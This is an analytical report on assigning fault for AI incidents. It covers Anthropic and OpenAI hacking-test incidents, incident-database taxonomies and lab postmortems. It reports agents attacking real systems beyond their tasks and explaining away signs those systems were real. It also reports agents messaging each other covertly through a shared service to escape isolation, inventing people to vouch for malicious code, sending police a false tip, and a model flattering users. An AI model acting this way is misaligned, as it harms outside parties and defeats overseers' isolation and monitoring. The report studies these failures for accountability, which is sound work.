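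The class includes people acting for the developer, so the label is the same whichever company made the mistake, but the remedy depends on which one did. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a rater would need the contract and the specifications to determine what each company should have done. Responsibility for the shared name is easier to assign, since Irregular chose it and could have looked it up before using it.

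Anthropic's prompts gave the models no limits on where to look for the flag. Companies that hire people to attack their systems normally tell them in writing which systems they may touch, so this precaution was also familiar and would have taken little effort. Anthropic now asks for explicit limits in every prompt, phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

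It is less certain how much such limits would have helped. In July, Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. In later re-runs, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if a reminder of the limits came right before its next action, but only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. That is discouraging for runs of more than a thousand actions. However, the investigators inserted these reminders when the model was already well on its way to doing harm, and limits set at the start might have prevented it from starting down that path.

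Relying on a single layer of defence is harder to judge. Anthropic says it depended largely on the configuration of the environment and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs. Continuous monitoring takes more resources than a network check, and although Anthropic built a real-time monitor within weeks of the discovery, that doesn't prove a careful lab would already have had one. The January incident is stronger evidence, because the early Opus 4.6 had reached the internet by the same route that the internal research model later used, and nobody noticed the transcript until August. If someone had read it in January, the companies could have closed that route before the later incident. A rater would want to know how many transcripts Anthropic was reviewing at the time and how it chose them.

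If what Anthropic told the models had been true, Mythos 5's actions would have been largely acceptable, because attacking a pretend repository could be a legitimate part of an exercise. The false statement was therefore a separate failure by Anthropic. But Mythos 5 also continued despite encountering a great deal of evidence that the statement was false. The prompts set no limits, so a rater needs other evidence that Anthropic did not intend this conduct. The earlier system cards provide some, because they had already treated milder forms of it as a problem.

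The misconfiguration cannot fully explain Mythos 5's conduct either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate government test in which the model was deliberately given internet access and exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs.

The false statement is less of an excuse for Opus 4.7, because it recognised that the company was real. It assumed that it had permission because the names matched and it could reach the site. When questioned later, it said in 75 per cent of its answers that it was authorised, but when the investigators asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that it was not. Its attack is a deviation, though the missing limits and the shared name made the mistake easier to make.

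Replaying the decisive moments with other models distinguishes these two cases. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it went ahead about three times in four, while every other Claude model went ahead less than half the time. This suggests a cause in Mythos 5's own training. From the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company, all the other models except Mythos 5.1 also went ahead about half the time or more. Either the situation makes the mistake likely or Anthropic's training encourages it. Rival labs would have to run the same test to show which, because this one compared only Anthropic's models.

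The internal research model's attack also counts as a deviation. The model took more care than Mythos 5 and tested whether the internet was real, but it interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue. In another experiment, the investigators gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The design of the exercise therefore contributed to the attack.

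The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before or during its attack but could not because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the systems it found, but Anthropic has not studied this incident as closely as the others. "Undetermined" is the safer label until someone reruns the task with a working command for giving up.

Reason's tree would not give a clear verdict on Mythos 5, because the verdict depends on whether the person *knowingly* broke a rule. Anthropic found contradictory answers and weak internal signs of doubt, but no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. An incident can be assigned to one of the three classes without settling what the model knew, but that still matters for choosing a remedy. The model may need better information if it cannot tell a real system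 from a simulated one, but it needs different training if it can tell and carries on.

### Known behaviour, unexpected incidents

Mythos 5's training may partly explain its conduct. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first included early versions of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The company doubted the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake "stemming from imperfect information".

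The company had seen a warning when it chose the more convenient model, but the warning was a difference within normal variation, which is weak evidence. The results that showed the value of such exercises came later. In those experiments, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of the exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4 for the released model. A rater who knows about the attack will be tempted to overlook this and call the choice negligence. To settle the label, a rater would need the original test results and the notes of the decision, with dates.

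The same problem of timing affects two of Anthropic's statements that seem to conflict. Anthropic says that earlier system cards had already described both kinds of misconduct, but also that its tests before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. Both statements can be true, because the company had seen models rationalise bad behaviour and act recklessly but had never tested them in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within its limits. It had also not closely tracked biased reasoning until this investigation.

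Even without the system cards, Anthropic could have foreseen that a model told to hack may attack real systems if it can reach them. Foreseeing that danger was enough to choose precautions, even though few people would have predicted that a model would attack the real internet for hours while explaining away signs that it was real. "Unforeseeable error" therefore does not fit the open network or the missing limits.

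The label is less clear for the inadequate tests. Anthropic names two earlier examples of such misconduct, involving Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. Mythos Preview was still in training in February 2026, so its system card could not have warned anyone before the January incident, and Fable 5 came later still. A rater would need to find older warnings before blaming the company for not testing for this behaviour ahead of that incident. For the later incidents, she would have to compare the dates of the cards and the runs. If the warnings came first, Anthropic already knew of the behaviour and had a reason to test for it, which counts against the company.

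### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially set to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As far as the public record shows, METR had not published its findings by early December 2026, so we don't yet know whether it agrees with Anthropic's verdict.

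METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that readers could mistake for this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) drew on extensive private data but concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research.

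For now, outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. The company has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run but not those of the other six. In July, it said it was withholding the five of those six it then knew about to protect the affected organisations. METR's findings could help most with the undetermined factors, especially the training of Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

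## What AI incident databases record about cause and fault

Few AI incidents come with as much evidence as Anthropic's. For most, the only lasting public account is an incident database entry compiled from news articles. A rater judging fault from such an entry has only its fields and what the journalists found out.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, when Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) copied it for *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document about an event. Editors then write a title and a short neutral description, and name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out moral judgements, guesses about motives and their own reading of anyone's intent. If a court or regulator has formally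 found a violation, editors can state that directly. A rater can therefore use the developer field to identify whose conduct to examine, but not to judge how careful that developer was.

Outside researchers have added three taxonomies to the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, each contributor is responsible for its own. One came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* page explains that two CSET annotators classified each incident independently and colleagues reviewed the results. The annotators recorded the sector, the kind of harm, whether the incident happened during a test, and how autonomously the system was running. The scale for autonomy runs from acting with nobody watching to only suggesting a decision to a person. A rater can use this scale to tell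 whether anyone was in a position to stop the system, but not whether someone should have been in that position.

CSET also used more than 200 of these cases to identify six mechanisms of harm, which *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* divides into intentional and unintentional. This division doesn't establish fault either, because a company can cause unintentional harm whether or not it takes reasonable care.

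The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) comes closest to recording causes. Annotators choose a technical failure, mark it "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did, and attach the passage that supports their choice. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is "generalization failure" (68 incidents), which means that a system performs poorly on cases unlike those it was trained on. The next is "unsafe exposure or access" (47). The most common potential failure is "limited dataset" (26). These technical causes don't establish fault, because a developer who trained a system on too little data may have been careless or may have used all the data that existed.

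AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It had 905 entries in May 2024, when Agarwal and Nene compared it with the AI Incident Database. The two had only six fields in common: the incident's number, headline, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC's other fields included the system's purpose, the issues it raised and how transparent it was. AIAAIC kept its contributors' details private and showed its data on harms only to premium members. Agarwal and Nene found that neither database had fields detailed enough to identify causes.

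The OECD's monitor is mostly automated and added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Users can filter the monitor's entries, but not by cause, intent or fault. The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, meant to make reports from different countries comparable.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of risks gathered from many documents. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). The incident tracker built on the repository takes its reports from the AI Incident Database rather than from direct submissions. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model has classified 1,600 incidents for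 the tracker, and the team has spot-checked the results but not yet completed a systematic validation. The model also rates each incident's severity in 13 categories of harm, according to the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

The table below shows which fields could help a rater assign each culpability class. The matches are loose because nobody designed these schemes to judge fault.

| Scheme and fields | Developer negligence | Model-driven deviation | Unforeseeable error |
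|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: developer, deployer, description | Names the party to examine | The description may mention that the system departed from its task | Nothing |
| CSET: autonomy, test conditions | Shows whether a person could have stepped in | Shows whether the system was acting alone | Nothing |
| GMF: known or potential technical failure | Some labels hint at a missing precaution, such as "unsafe exposure or access" | Names a technical fault, but not the instruction or limit it breached | Names the fault, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it |
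| AIAAIC: developer, deployer, issues, transparency | Names the party to examine | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| OECD monitor: filters | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| MIT: entity and intent | "Human, unintentional" or "AI, unintentional" | "AI, unintentional" or "AI, intentional" | Usually "AI, unintentional" |

The last column is the emptiest because a rater can call an error unforeseeable only after searching for earlier warnings, and none of these schemes has a field for the result.

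### Why the labels do not match

MIT's causal taxonomy looks the most useful for judging fault because it records who caused a risk and whether they meant to. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for an earlier set of 988 incidents, which software also classified.

| Field | Labels and number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
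| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The page does not show how many incidents have each pair of labels, but the totals give a minimum for one pair. Only 289 incidents lack the label "AI", so at least 271 of the 560 unintentional incidents have it. These incidents could belong to any of the three culpability classes. For example, an annotator could label an incident "AI" and "unintentional" whether a shopping agent ignored its spending limit, overspent because its developer skipped an obvious test, or failed in a way that no careful developer could have expected.

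The taxonomy was designed for risks, and annotators choose the entity that a source presents as the main cause. If a journalist writes that a chatbot invented a refund policy, the label is likely to be "AI", even if the company had never tested the chatbot. The label "human" covers developers who choose poor training data, people who design a system to do harm, and users who misuse one. The intent field separates most fraudsters from careless engineers, but a careless developer and a careless user get the same labels in both fields.

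By the same arithmetic, at least 127 incidents are labeled both "AI" and "intentional", but the AI systems did not necessarily do harm on purpose. Annotators mark a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the definition does not specify whose goal. One of its examples is an AI system that somebody programmed to deceive. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the result was part of the model's plan but not what Anthropic wanted, so two annotators could reasonably choose opposite labels. A false alarm from Matthias's cancer-screening system could also count as "intentional" because its designers expected some false alarms, even though nobody did anything wrong.

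The taxonomy of risk domains on the same page has a category much closer to model-driven deviation, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". This is one of five subdomains of system safety and failures, a domain with 261 incidents. Of these, 253 are under "lack of capability or robustness", which leaves at most eight for the other four subdomains. Deviations may have been rare in the news when these incidents happened, or the software may have classed them as ordinary malfunctions.

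A rater could misread the timing totals in a similar way. About 97 per cent of incidents are labelled "after deployment", probably because that is when the harm appeared, but the mistake behind the harm may have been made much earlier. For example, if a developer trains a recruitment tool on biased data, applicants suffer only once employers use the tool.

Trends in these labels are also hard to interpret. The software labelled 42 per cent of the 988 incidents intentional, while the figure was 51 per cent in a version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* that covered more incidents. Scams may have become more common, since fraud and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious-use incidents in that version. But the classifier may also have changed, and without a validation study nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the software.

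None of these schemes has a field for how much care was due. An annotator would need to know which precautions were available, roughly how burdensome they would have been, and what the developer knew at the time. The intent field cannot substitute for this, because negligent harm, like blameless harm, is normally unintentional.

### One incident in two schemes

An Australian woman agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the software reportedly wrote in her medical record, falsely, that she used psychedelic mushrooms. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the database's front page, listed this as incident 1695 in September 2026.

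Under MIT's causal taxonomy, the entity here is "AI", the intent is "unintentional" and the timing is "after deployment". An annotator could choose these labels from the headline alone.

The culpability classes take more work, because a rater needs evidence about each contributing factor.

| Contributing factor | Party that could have changed it | Evidence needed | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|---|
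| The scribe invented a statement | Vendor | The recording, and what the vendor had said the scribe should do | Model-driven deviation, if the vendor had said it should record only what people said |
| The vendor sold a scribe that could do this | Vendor | Error rates in tests, earlier complaints, warnings to clinics | Undetermined |
| The statement stayed in the record | Clinic | Whether a doctor had to check each note, and how much time she had | Undetermined |

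Suppose the vendor had measured how often its scribe invented things and told clinics to check every note before saving it. If the urologist skipped the check, the negligence was probably on the clinic's side. But if the vendor had advertised the notes as ready to file, the vendor was probably negligent. The two cases call for different remedies, but all three MIT labels are the same in both.

### What news reports leave out

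Public sources can sometimes support a detailed analysis. *From Incidents to Insights* describes a 2022 study of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The study identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. This was possible because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

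The database's editors have tried to fill this gap with information from the companies. Since 2023 they have tagged some reports as "responses", meaning official public statements by an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. A response must directly acknowledge the incident and may also explain what happened, why, and how the organisation will prevent a recurrence.

*From Incidents to Insights* tested how well this works, using a 10 March 2025 copy of the database that contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The researchers sorted all the incidents by developer, deployer and harmed group, then read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents with at least one tagged response and compared similar incidents with and without responses. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only 5 met the core definition. No developer or deployer appeared to have submitted any of the 163.

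Many of the other 158 contained reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers. In the rest, companies answered questions from journalists or regulators and often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under made-up authors' names, its publisher said it had licensed the articles from another company, which had assured it that humans wrote them. After a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adapt it to their own practice. Both statements may be true, but they don't show what checks each company had made.

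Even the five official responses contained little that a rater could use. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a security firm's report on a robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but gave no technical detail about what they had learned or would do differently.

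Incidents did not seem more likely to draw a response when the responsible company was known. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. This is weak evidence about companies' willingness to explain themselves, because editors also tagged outsiders' reactions as responses, and these were especially common when nobody knew who had made the system. Editors may also have missed statements that nobody submitted, and the study ended before the labs' disclosures of 2026. The study does show that the people who know why a system failed seldom contribute to this database.

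*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) similarly found, from 202 privacy and ethical incidents, that both developers and users report too little. It still classified causes and responsible parties, and traced many incidents to organisational failings, so public sources can be useful for studying fault. But a broad pattern across many cases is much easier to defend than a finding that one named company was negligent.

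Companies listed on a stock exchange also have to report to investors, and Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether AI incidents appear in those reports. They matched 307 incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US securities regulator from the following 12 months.

| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents |
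|---|---|
| Identified the incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Reported a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| Discussed the type of technology or harm in general terms | 278 (90.6%) |
| Contained nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Even the general discussion matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have financial or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise self-driving cars.

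The low count is probably not an artefact of the search. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found no specific disclosures they had missed. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 167 of the 307 incidents, but leaving them out barely changed the result. One of the three legal cases arguably belonged in the top row, which would raise the count from four to five.

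None of this shows that the companies broke any rules. Securities law concerns what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the companies had no general duty to report AI incidents to investors. They may also have discussed incidents in press releases or on their websites, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. The study also leaves out companies without a US listing. In practice, when a news report lacks the company's own account, a rater will seldom find it in securities filings.

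Sometimes a developer has no information about an incident involving its model. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for incident reporting that does not depend on developers, partly because people can now run capable models on their own computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs of what the worm did and might never learn that its model was involved.

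### A record with room for fault

To record culpability, a database would need fields for the evidence as well as the verdict. The record proposed below follows the procedure for raters set out earlier. Some of its parts already exist, such as GMF's "known" and "potential" labels and CSET's use of two annotators.

| Field | Who fills it in | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in order, without causes | Developer or deployer, or a database editor if neither reports | Within days | Everyone |
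| Harm | Someone who will not judge the conduct | Within days, then updated | Everyone, without victims' names |
| Model version, instructions and permissions | Developer and deployer | Within days | Version public, the rest confidential |
| Activity log and earlier test results | Developer and deployer | Saved at once, handed over within weeks | Independent reviewers only |
| Contributing factors, and who could have changed each | Independent reviewers | Within weeks | Everyone |
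| Dated warning signs, and where reviewers looked for them | Developer and deployer, then independent reviewers | Within weeks | Summary public, documents confidential |
| Available precautions, their rough cost, and which ones each party took | Developer and deployer, then independent reviewers | Within weeks | Summary public, documents confidential |
| Label for each factor, with reasons | Two independent reviewers, working separately | After the fields above | Reviewers at first, everyone once the review is complete |
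| Reply | Each party named | Before a label becomes public | Everyone |
| Changes to the record | Database editor | At every change | Everyone |

The fields for warning signs and precautions are the most important additions because they record what a party knew and what it could have done. For the medical scribe, the warning signs field might include a complaint that another clinic sent the vendor months earlier, and the precautions field might include a setting that highlights any sentence in the notes with no match in the recording. Other vendors could use both facts even if reviewers never decided who was negligent.

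An independent body has to receive the confidential parts. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends that companies report to an outside body, such as a government agency or professional association, and that reporting be mandatory for some incidents. Companies can already report attacks that involve AI, such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, through a confidential site that MITRE, an American non-profit, opened in 2025. Reviewers would leave individual employees' names out of the record.

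A company could withhold its logs so that its incident is labeled "undetermined". To discourage this, the public part of the record could show what reviewers asked for, when they asked, and whether they received it. Readers could then distinguish a company that refused to answer from one that nobody had asked. Refusing would not prove negligence, because a company may have legal or security reasons for keeping a document private.

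Reviewers also need to avoid filling gaps in the evidence with assumptions about what usually happens. CSET instructed its AI Incident Database annotators to record discrimination only on clear evidence, to choose "unsure" if accounts conflicted, and never to rely on expectation alone. The same rule would stop a reviewer from assuming that a start-up skipped its tests because start-ups often do.

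Completing the full record for every incident in a database of about 1,600 would be far too much work. Reviewers could complete it for the most serious incidents and a small random sample of the rest, and mark the others "not investigated". The random sample matters because serious incidents may have different causes from ordinary ones. The sample would represent only the incidents in the database, since most AI failures never reach the news.

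### Whether to publish a verdict

The simplest alternative is to leave fault out of the public record, as the AI Incident Database largely does now. Its editors can record an event quickly from a single article, and they do not have to defend a judgement they lack the evidence to make. A mistaken public finding of negligence can do real damage, and trained reviewers in medicine often disagreed even when they had the whole case file. An early verdict can also stay on record after the evidence no longer supports it, as Anthropic's first one would in any database that had copied it and never checked again.

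Fault labels might deter developers from reporting to a confidential scheme, which depends on companies volunteering what they know. This is less of a concern for news-based databases, because developers contribute almost nothing to them now.

Leaving out fault can also mislead readers, who will draw conclusions from whatever labels they find. Someone who sees that 699 of 988 incidents have "AI" as their main cause may conclude that companies were responsible for few of them, even though an incident with that label may still involve a careless developer. If a database has no information on precautions, engineers also can't use it to learn which check would have prevented a failure, and the AI Incident Database was originally created to help engineers avoid repeated mistakes.

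Databases would do better to publish the evidence about care first and the culpability label later. Editors working from news articles could add any warnings and precautions that their sources document, along with the companies' replies, and leave the label blank. Reviewers would publish a label only after they had seen the logs and the named parties had replied. The record would attribute the label to the reviewers, as editors already attribute findings to courts and regulators. Under this rule, the entry on the medical scribe would have no label yet, but it could show whether anyone had asked the vendor how often its software invents things, and what the vendor replied.

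## How AI labs and evaluators report their own failures

Some companies and evaluators have published accounts of their own failures, and these contain evidence that incident databases usually lack. Most follow the practice of the blameless postmortem, which AI labs adopted from software engineering.

### The blameless postmortem

John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularized the practice with a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. After an outage, Etsy's engineers described in detail what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected, without fear of punishment. Allspaw borrowed much of his reasoning from Dekker. An engineer who breaks a website usually thought her action was sensible at the time. If her colleagues conclude only that she was careless, they never find out why it seemed sensible, and somebody else will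 do the same thing. She is still accountable in that she must explain the failure and help prevent the next one.

Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how the company reviews its own failures. Teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem, such as any loss of data or a failure that monitoring missed. Engineers record the timeline, contributing causes and planned repairs, and colleagues review the draft. The engineers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

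That assumption encourages people to talk, but it also settles most of the questions in a culpability tree in advance. Suppose an engineer silences an alarm after forty false alarms in a week, and so misses the one real warning. Her team's postmortem would explain why she silenced it and list "adjust the alarm" as a repair. A rater would also want to know who had left the alarm in that state all week, whether anybody had complained, and what a comparable team would have done. The writers may mention these things, but the format has no step for deciding how much care was due.

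This matters little inside a company, where managers can deal with the rare reckless act separately, but it matters more when the company publishes the result. Allspaw wanted to protect employees from their employer, and an employer can accept his argument without giving itself the same protection.

### Five accounts from 2025 and 2026

The longest account concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, including an internal research model it did not intend to release. It ran the models as agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, used that service to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and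 collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists several earlier signals. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using such a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The software service failed under the load on 4 July, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and soon found another weakness that nobody had known about.

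OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models might be responsible, when credentials its agents had collected turned out to match ones stolen from Hugging Face.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience later that month. AISI's *Incident Report*, dated 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to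 vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around data restrictions. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip.

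In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. In an explanation published on 2 May, the company said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed to this behaviour. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

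Later that month Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up alleged violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's standing instructions. It said someone had bypassed its review process and broken its policies, but did not name the person or explain the motive.

| | Hugging Face break-in | UK government test | False police tip and similar actions | GPT-4o flattery | Grok's instructions |
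|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | AISI's security team | Anthropic | Users, and OpenAI | Users |
| Time to first public account | 10 days from the first intrusion | 10 days from the first action, 7 from discovery | 83 days for the police tip | 4 days | About a day |
| Main causes named | Unknown software flaws, impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents | Persistent models, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet, weak monitoring | Models working around restrictions | New training signals, tests that missed flattery | An unauthorised change |
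| Who is at fault | Nobody by name, with most emphasis on the models | AISI in part | Mostly the models | OpenAI's decision to launch | An unnamed person |
| Main remedies | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, rules for pausing tests | Network limits, live monitoring | No live internet in internal tests, changes to training | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Published instructions, compulsory review |
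| Outside check | METR and Redwood Research on the models, CrowdStrike on key findings | METR review planned | Police confirmed the tip | None named | None named |
| Class implied | Deviation and unforeseeable error | Deviation and negligence | Deviation | Negligence | None of the three |

### Whether the evidence supports the implied verdict

OpenAI attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which suggests an unforeseeable error as well as misbehaviour by its models. The evidence of misbehaviour is strong, since METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. "Unforeseeable" fits the software flaws that nobody had known about, but not the broader danger that agents might escape through the shared software service. By 5 July, OpenAI had already seen agents use that service to reach the internet and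 had found an intruder in control of it.

OpenAI says that its leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. That explains the decision, but other staff had known about such messages since May, and their knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI could also have taken precautions. It removed the software service from the environment after the July break-in, and it could have done so before restarting the tests, although some research would have had to wait. It was already monitoring the chain of thought of agents that wrote code for its employees. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

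This points to developer negligence, at least in the decision to restart the tests. The 27 June decision is harder to judge, because hindsight makes one alert stand out from the others that on-call staff may have been handling. A rater would need the notes behind both decisions.

OpenAI also stresses that the tests ran without the safeguards its customers get. It found that under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this kind of test. That does not excuse how OpenAI ran the test, since a lab that removes one set of safeguards has more reason to check the others. After OpenAI's first announcement in July, a critic named Klingebiel told the news outlet SAN that the company was in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model" (*Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*).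 The August report is less open to this criticism because it includes the missed warnings, though it does not call any of them a mistake.

AISI comes closer to accepting fault. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The dates support a finding of negligence. OpenAI announced on 21 July that models in a hacking test had broken into a real company, and AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. AISI may have had time to pause its test in those four days, though not to redesign it. Since AISI runs its own tests, a rater would attribute the negligence to AISI, not to Anthropic or OpenAI.

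The models' conduct in the British test needs its own label. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. But agents did similar things in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Deviation is therefore a reasonable label for the conduct in those runs, provided it broke a standard the developer had already published.

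Anthropic's explanation in October is "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction instead of stopping when Claude cannot complete a task as given. This fits a model that reaches data behind a fee, which is model-driven deviation, but it fits the police tip much less well. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as the company admits in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

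An agent that performs tasks on random web pages will obviously come across forms. Anthropic had already thought of purchases and accounts and could easily have added a line about forms to the instructions, so the omission is better classed as developer negligence. Inventing a witness's memory may also be a deviation, because honesty is among Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Anthropic says only that persistence explains most of the behaviour it reported, which doesn't rule out either label. But a reader who remembers only that general explanation will probably put the tip in the wrong class.

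In its postmortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI implied that it had been negligent, disclosing that its testers had raised a concern before the launch. The model's flattery of users was also a deviation, because OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already prohibited it. OpenAI called its decision to launch wrong but didn't name anyone who took part in it. This shows that a company can accept fault in a postmortem without blaming individual employees.

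xAI did roughly the opposite. It blamed an individual, and an outsider cannot tell whether that was fair without knowing the person's reasons. Grok itself had followed its instructions, so there was no deviation. If somebody could get around the review of instructions for a bot with a huge audience, the weakness in the process was xAI's responsibility. The company also had a warning. In February 2025, one of its founders had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Developer negligence is therefore the better label for the weak review process, whatever the individual deserved. xAI's remedies point the same way, because it promised a review that employees could not bypass.

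### Why some reports are more candid

A lab is less able to stay silent when someone else has discovered the failure. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, and in late July it published a 23-page account to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's own update that day was seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later. But Hugging Face could describe only what had happened in its own systems, and it could not have known about the 27 June alert unless OpenAI had told it.

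Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Whatever the law required, the company could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out, so it deserves some credit for the disclosure. It also decided how much detail to give. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it acknowledges that it therefore said less about each case.

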